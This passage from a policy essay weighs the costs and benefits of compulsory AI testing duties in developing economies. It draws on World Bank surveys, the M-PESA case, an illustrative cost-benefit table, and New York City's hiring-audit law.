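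The arithmetic on small firms is hard to dispute, but large firms also complain about compliance costs. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), companies in Bangladesh, especially large ones, name the cost of complying with regulations as one of the main obstacles to adopting new hardware or software. These complaints are about regulation in general, not testing duties in particular, and small firms may complain less because inspectors seldom visit them.

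The argument that testing duties cause harmful delay depends on how much a country loses by waiting. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act quickly. Another World Bank report warns that late adopters may lose export markets and good jobs, because developing countries are competing with each other as well as with rich countries.

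The World Bank mostly wants governments to move faster on electricity, internet connections, skills and better institutions. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people had electricity in 2023, and about a quarter used the internet in 2024. A three-month test does little to delay AI adoption in places that will wait ten years for electricity.

Adopting AI early doesn't always help. In a Kenyan trial that the World Bank describes, small business owners received an assistant built on GPT-4. Businesses that were already doing well improved, but those without the practices needed to use the advice did worse, so a delay would have helped them.

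Skilled people are in short supply, but demand can reduce the shortage. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a British government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance (testing, auditing and related services) in 2024, with more than 12,500 employees. Britain has no general AI law, so much of that demand must have come from customers and existing regulators. A poorer country could also build such an industry, but it would take years, and a testing duty that starts next spring has to rely on the people available now.

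The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) argues that innovation and regulation do not necessarily conflict, since businesses want predictable rules and a badly tested system can put people off AI. But it warns that rules written in the EU, the United States or China may protect consumers at the expense of growth, which poorer countries often need more. It therefore recommends that governments compare the costs and benefits of each rule before adopting it. This objection to copying foreign laws does not necessarily rule out a testing duty designed domestically.

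Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that indebted governments have little money for expensive AI industrial policies, but could still encourage adoption by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use AI. This is mainly an argument against large subsidies. The shortage of money also makes it harder for a government to pay for everyone's tests, but "better governance" could equally mean having a well-run testing duty or having none.

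### The reply that safety helps innovation

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) reject the trade-off between safety and innovation. They argue that safety is a condition of lasting innovation because people adopt technology they trust and investors prefer stable rules. In a conference abstract, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call the choice between the two a "false dichotomy".

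Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send and store money by phone. They attribute its success to institutional backing and strong security, which reassured users. This is plausible, but M-PESA is a weak argument for a legal duty to test, because the phone company Safaricom launched it in 2007, when Kenya had no law on mobile money. The central bank reviewed the risks and sent a letter saying it had no objection. Customers' money went into a trust account at a commercial bank so Safaricom could not spend it. Parliament did not pass a law on payment systems until 2011.

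An opponent of regulation could therefore also cite M-PESA in support of their position. The central bank identified the worst possible outcome, made sure there was a safeguard against it, and let the service start. AI regulators could do the same with many products, but they would have to find the right safeguard for each.

M-PESA users could also check the service for themselves. Someone who sends money to her mother knows within minutes whether it has arrived, so trust grows with each transfer. But a person refused a benefit by a scoring system may never find out that the software was wrong. People could trust such a system for years without good reason, so a ministry could not treat their trust as evidence that the system is accurate.

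The evidence on trust also weakens the argument that testing increases adoption by making people trust AI more. In a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, cited by the World Bank, 57 per cent of people in emerging economies trusted AI, against 39 per cent in advanced ones. Wiaterek and colleagues acknowledge that trust is already high in poorer countries. If so, a lack of trust can't be the main thing holding back adoption there, and testing won't increase adoption much in the short run. It would instead help preserve that trust by reducing the chance of a disaster that destroys it.

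Testing duties may still be worthwhile as a safeguard against harmful errors. In the Netherlands, an AI system led officials to falsely accuse parents of child-benefit fraud. The scandal affected 26,000 parents, and the government resigned. The World Bank also describes a widow who lost her subsidised grain because software confused her late husband with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and campaigners later found thousands of similar exclusions.

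Some of the figures that Wiaterek and colleagues use are less reliable. They write that cybercrime cost African countries 10 per cent of their GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. The two figures cannot both be right, because Africa's GDP was about $2.7 trillion that year and $4.12 billion is roughly 0.15 per cent of that. That is still a lot of money, but it does not suggest that cybercrime is crippling the continent's economy.

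They also cite a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica that hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4 per cent of GDP. The attack is a good argument for spending on cybersecurity, since backups and better-protected networks might have limited the damage, but a duty to test chatbots or credit-scoring software would not have stopped it.

The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost more than $2 billion and never operated, which Wiaterek and colleagues blame on a failure to consider local risks. Those risks stopped the project after the builders had already spent the money. A government buying AI can make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it signs a five-year contract before arranging a test.

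### When a test pays

Neither side's general claim settles whether a particular test is worth its cost. A simple rule does better. A test pays when:

chance of a serious fault × loss from the fault × share of the loss the test prevents > cost of the test + cost of delay

The table covers a chatbot that advises 100,000 farmers and a system that decides which of a million households receive a welfare payment. All its figures are illustrative.

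| | Farming chatbot | Welfare-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault | 10% | 20% |
| Loss from the fault | $200,000 | $3,600,000 |
| Share of the loss the test prevents | 60% | 50% |
| **Expected saving** | **$12,000** | **$360,000** |
| Cost of the test | $18,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of delay | $4,000 | $120,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$22,000** | **$220,000** |

If the chatbot gives bad advice on a common pest and 5,000 farmers lose $40 each by following it, the total loss is $200,000. The test saves $12,000 on average but costs $22,000, so a single country would do better without it.

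A fault in the welfare system wrongly stops payments to 10,000 households, and each loses $30 a month for a year before anyone corrects it. The test delays the system by three months, and the ministry loses $40,000 in administrative savings each month. The test is still worth $140,000 more than it costs.

The chatbot's test would be worthwhile if enough countries shared it. Suppose $15,000 of the $18,000 pays for software, questions and answers approved by crop scientists, and the other $3,000 pays local farmers and advisers to check the results. Five countries that grow the same crops and speak the same language could split the $15,000. Each country's costs would then be $3,000 for its share, $3,000 for local checks and $4,000 for the delay. The total of $10,000 is less than the expected saving of $12,000. With three countries, each would break even.

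Sharing can also cause delay. If the five governments took an extra month to agree on the questions, and this cost each of them another $4,000, the test would again cost more than it saved. They should agree on the questions before any of them has a product waiting.

Sharing saves much less on the welfare system's test, because each country has its own benefit rules and records. If only $30,000 of the $100,000 paid for work that others could reuse, splitting that $30,000 among five countries would save each one $24,000. The test was worth doing even without this saving.

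The harm from a delay depends on when it happens as much as on how long the test takes. Farmers may lose almost nothing by waiting a month in the dry season, but a month's delay at planting time could harm them more than the fault would. The ministry could avoid most of its three-month delay by testing the welfare system while it trains the staff who will use it. A developer can also release a product to a thousand users first and test it on them with their consent, which delays most of the potential harm but only part of the benefit.

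The chance of a serious fault is the hardest number to estimate, because the test is meant to find faults. But a government only needs to know whether the chance is above about 12 per cent, the point at which the welfare test becomes worth its cost on the table's other assumptions. An official could start with a cheap check, such as asking whether the developers tested the system on every group it will score. If they did not, the chance is probably well above 12 per cent.

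The rule also shows why governments might need to make testing compulsory. Many tests are worth doing for the country but not for whoever would have to pay for them. When the welfare system wrongly refuses a household, the ministry keeps the money, so the households' loss of $3.6 million appears in its accounts as a saving. A ministry that looked only at its own budget would never pay for the test. Similarly, a company that sells a farming chatbot pays for the test, but the farmers bear the crop losses.

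A wrongly stopped payment is a loss to the country as a whole, though an economist might see it as only a transfer from a household to the state, because $30 matters far more to a family that needs it for food than to a treasury. The family may also go into debt, sell a cow or spend days trying to get the decision reversed, none of which benefits the state.

### What surveys and experiments have measured

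Few researchers have measured how testing duties affect adoption. The closest evidence is a World Bank survey of 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. Firms that didn't use AI chose their main reason from seven options, including laws and regulations. The most common reasons were that they knew too little about AI and that it was too expensive.

The survey suggests that regulation isn't the main thing holding firms back at present. None of the six countries has a general AI law like Vietnam's, so the firms surveyed don't face a strict testing duty, and the survey can't show what effect one would have.

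The World Bank also asked governments what limited their own use of AI. In low- and lower-middle-income economies, about 43 per cent of those that answered cited a lack of relevant policies, guidelines or standards. This supports the claim that rules can help adoption, since an official with no guidance may decide it's safer to buy nothing. But only 24 such economies took part, so that figure represents about ten governments. Clear written guidance might also satisfy most of them without compulsory tests.

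Europe should eventually produce the best evidence, but its strictest duties have been delayed. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into products to August 2028. Industry had pressed for the change, and the technical standards were late. Companies can't comply efficiently with a testing duty until they know what the test is, and Vietnam may face the same problem.

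Estimates of what the EU's AI Act will cost are disputed. One policy paper put the cost to the EU's economy at €31 billion, using figures from the Centre for European Policy Studies. The Centre replied that the paper had used false assumptions and combined the figures misleadingly. Ministers in emerging economies who hear the €31 billion figure from lobbyists should treat it as a contested forecast.

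According to the Tony Blair Institute, India's IT ministry told technology companies in 2024 to get government approval before launching new AI tools, a stricter requirement than a testing duty, but withdrew it after they protested. The requirement ended too soon to show any effect on adoption. The companies' complaint was reasonable, because a firm can plan for a test with published methods and a known price, but not for an approval that may take two weeks or a year.

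In regulatory sandboxes, regulators watch companies try out products. The World Bank cites a study of six AI sandboxes (three in Latin America, two in Africa and one in Thailand), which found them most useful for teaching officials how AI systems work. That is valuable, but it provides little evidence about whether more people end up using AI.

Sandboxes can also be expensive. Financial technology sandboxes have cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million each to run. A million dollars would pay for about 55 tests like the one done on the farming chatbot. The World Bank warns that a badly designed sandbox can take staff away from ordinary supervision, and that companies may shape the rules if the regulator is passive. A regulator with five employees should probably learn by testing a few products already on sale instead.

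Audits after launch offer more encouraging evidence. In a 2019 study cited by the World Bank, Raji and Buolamwini found that AI suppliers publicly named for bias in an audit greatly reduced their errors within months, while competitors the audit had not covered did not. The named suppliers could keep selling their products while they fixed them, so the audit caused no delay. Such audits would not be enough for a system whose first mistake could kill someone, but they would suit many others.

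### New York's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a testing duty since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to study it. Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the software for bias by race and gender every year, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor's main measure is the impact ratio. This is the rate at which the software selects people from one group, divided by the highest rate for any group. If it recommends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Almost any country could copy this simple calculation, but the ratio doesn't show whether the software chose the best applicants, or whether the men and women who applied were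 equally qualified.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audits from 18, or 4.6 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. The share of employers breaking the law is unknown because the investigators could not tell how many of the 391 it covered. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its managers' involvement makes it exempt.

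Even the published audits were not always useful to applicants. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a Cornell University report that found most employers who complied hid the information among other disclosures or wrote it in jargon.

The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city department responsible had found one.

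The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. They can build up daily, so a company that ignored the law for months could owe more than the price of an audit. But a company that expects the department to miss its violation has little reason to pay for an audit.

New York's audit law may have put some employers off AI. Columbia News Service reported that wary employers were stepping back from hiring tools. Few employers published an audit, so the cost of audits is unlikely to explain a wide retreat. Uncertainty about what the law covered and fear of bad publicity are more likely causes. New York may have suffered some of the harm that critics of testing duties predict, even though the law led to few tests.

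Emerging economies could easily do worse, because their regulators often have less money. In a survey that the World Bank cites, 43 per cent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 per cent in high-income countries.

Every employer that uses hiring software could also be required to file a one-page form, which would take an hour to fill in. Employers that think they are exempt would add a sentence explaining why. Inspectors would then know which companies use the software, and could check a few claimed exemptions each month instead of guessing which employers to visit.

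### Cheaper ways to require tests

The most common compromise is to make duties stricter for riskier systems. The cost-benefit rule supports this, since an AI system used in welfare can do far more damage than a tool that suggests job titles. Padmanabhuni, of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that he wants voluntary standards for low-risk products and binding rules for high-risk systems and frontier models.

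The difficulty is deciding which systems are risky. New York and Vietnam both let a company avoid the strictest duties if a person takes part in the decision, even when that person usually follows the software. A government could instead look at how often people follow the software. If officers accept 98 per cent of its recommendations, the regulator should treat the software as the decision-maker. Most software already records who accepted which recommendations, so this would cost little to check.

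In India in September 2026, Mangalwedhe advocated another compromise, binding the organisations that use AI but not the developers of the underlying models. He argued that India mostly uses models developed elsewhere, so a blanket AI law would burden the start-ups and Indian offices of multinational companies that build on those models. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a frontier model or if a system in use caused widespread harm. The Tony Blair Institute also advises governments to focus on the stages they can see most clearly, such as deployment.

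Requiring the organisations that use a model to test it makes sense for errors that arise in use. A bank, for example, knows its borrowers, and a regulator can visit the bank. The requirement makes less sense for faults in the model itself, because it multiplies the fixed costs that worry small firms. Suppose 100 clinics build services on the same foreign model, and each pays $5,000 to check whether it gives dangerous advice about medicines. Together they spend $500,000, mostly on the same questions. The developer could run the test once and give everyone the results.

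A small country may be unable to order a foreign developer to test its product, but the country's clinics can ask for test results before they buy. The health ministry could write one standard clause for all their contracts. The clinics would then have to test only what they had added or changed, and how well the service worked in their patients' languages.

Governments can also accept foreign test results, which saves money and makes companies less likely to avoid a small market because of its unusual rules. Companies sometimes threaten to leave even large markets. In 2025, after a tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against it for breaking consumer and privacy laws, Meta said it might withdraw from Nigeria, Africa's most populous country. Malawi, a much smaller market, would be more vulnerable to such a threat, and every extra test that only Malawi requires gives companies another reason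 to stay away.

The government should ask for test results, since certificates often don't cover how a system behaves. Colorado and Texas let companies defend themselves in court by showing that they followed the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. A company can follow such a framework carefully and still sell a system that makes mistakes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the same point about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, under which an organisation's procedures are certified, not the behaviour of the systems it uses.

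Poorer countries also have little influence on what the standards cover. According to the World Bank, developing countries make up only a third of the members of the international committee that writes many of these standards. A government can accept a foreign test of whether a chatbot resists hacking and still require its own test of the chatbot's advice in Chichewa. It should say in advance which foreign tests it accepts, or each company will have to negotiate separately.

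Paying for tests with public money would be the most direct way to ease the burden on small firms. At $18,000 a test, 100 tests a year would cost $1.8 million. Vietnam or Kenya could afford that, though a heavily indebted government might have to cut other spending. Governments could recover part of the money by charging large suppliers more than their own tests cost.

The evidence that such help works is indirect. Tunisia's Startup Act gives eligible young companies benefits including tax exemptions and easier access to foreign currency. According to the World Bank, those companies were 18 percentage points more likely to survive than others, but they added only slightly more workers, an average of 2 compared with 1.8. Companies that qualified may have been more promising to begin with, and the act doesn't pay for AI tests. Still, the example suggests that governments can help start-ups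 without excusing them from safety rules.

If the state pays for testing, it should choose the tester and publish the results, because a company with a voucher has an incentive to look for a lenient tester. Paying for tests doesn't reduce delays, and free tests could lengthen them if a hundred companies queued for three qualified testers. The government could promise an answer within 60 days and let a lower-risk product launch on a small scale if the testers missed the deadline. A system that could cut off a family's income should not launch until testing is finished.
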